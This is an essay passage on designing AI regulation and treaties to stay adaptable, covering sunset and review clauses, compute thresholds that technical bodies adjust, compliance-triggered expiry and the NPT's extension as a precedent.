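A temporary AI rule could have lasting effects where it helps people to coordinate. If a law required independent testing, hospitals might get used to seeing the results and keep demanding them after the law expired. A temporary halt to training would be different, because each developer would still gain by starting again on the day it ended.

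Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) recommends a presumption against temporary laws. She objects that Congress uses expiry dates to make laws look less expensive and to avoid budget rules. The number of American tax provisions with expiry dates rose from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s to more than a hundred about ten years later. She also doubts that expiry dates tend to give lawmakers better information.

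A milder option is a review clause, which obliges officials to examine a rule by a certain date but leaves it in force. This prevents a good rule from lapsing by accident, though a bad rule can remain even after a critical report. Many American states review their agencies under the threat of abolition. A study summarised by the Mercatus Center concludes that legislatures benefit mainly because the threat gives them more bargaining power over what agencies do. An AI regulator under such a threat would have to listen to legislators, including those the industry had persuaded.

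### Thresholds that officials can change

Another way to keep a rule open to change is to fix its purpose in law and let a technical body adjust the numbers, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol do when they tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Limits on computing power badly need this. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 within three years to stop the same capability. No legislature is likely to vote for cuts that steep every year.

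Parson argues that early controls must be able to tighten as well as loosen, and that technical bodies need some say over which activities a rule covers. He accepts that this moves power from elected politicians to experts. A legislature could limit the shift by setting a range for the threshold and requiring a vote on anything outside it.

Governments have to build this flexibility in early because, as Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future*, the design of the first AI institutions will constrain or help whatever comes later. The EU has started to do this with the AI Act, which *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) describes as potentially one of the most adaptive EU digital laws because of its codes of practice and its regulatory sandboxes, where companies test systems under supervision.

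But flexible provisions have no effect until someone uses them. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give member states another year to set up their sandboxes, as part of the Act's wider delay. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 had a working sandbox at the time.

### Why flexible rules are less credible

Companies invest less in complying with a rule that may soon disappear. Suppose a testing laboratory costs 10 to build and saves a company 4 a year while a rule is in force. The laboratory saves 20 if the rule lasts five years but only 8 if it lasts two, so a company that expects the rule to last two years will not build it. The rule then produces poor results, which its opponents can cite when it comes up for renewal.

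As one remedy, Ginsburg and colleagues suggest starting the countdown to a law's expiry only when people comply with it. A law might expire after eighteen months of high compliance, so companies that resisted it would only prolong it. This requires an easy way to measure compliance. Inspectors can detect tobacco smoke with a sensor and could count the chips in a known data centre, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a company had tested its models honestly.

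The problem is worse between rival governments. Each must expect the other to prepare for the end of a treaty, for example by stockpiling chips or designing its next model. If both spent the last six months getting ready to race, a two-year treaty would lose a quarter of its period of restraint, while a twenty-year treaty would lose only 2.5%. Very short agreements could make the race more intense once they ended.

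The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows a possible compromise. It came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, which gave governments time to build trust in it and a real opportunity to reconsider. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, which also made its unequal bargain permanent.

An AI treaty could similarly combine parts with different lifetimes. Inspections could continue for decades, since neither side would give up much without them. A technical body could revise the training limit every year, while the least tested powers, such as restrictions on research, could expire after a few years unless members renewed them. Rivals would trust the adjustable limit more if the treaty stated in advance what evidence would justify raising it. Otherwise each would suspect the other of requesting a higher limit because it had fallen behind.
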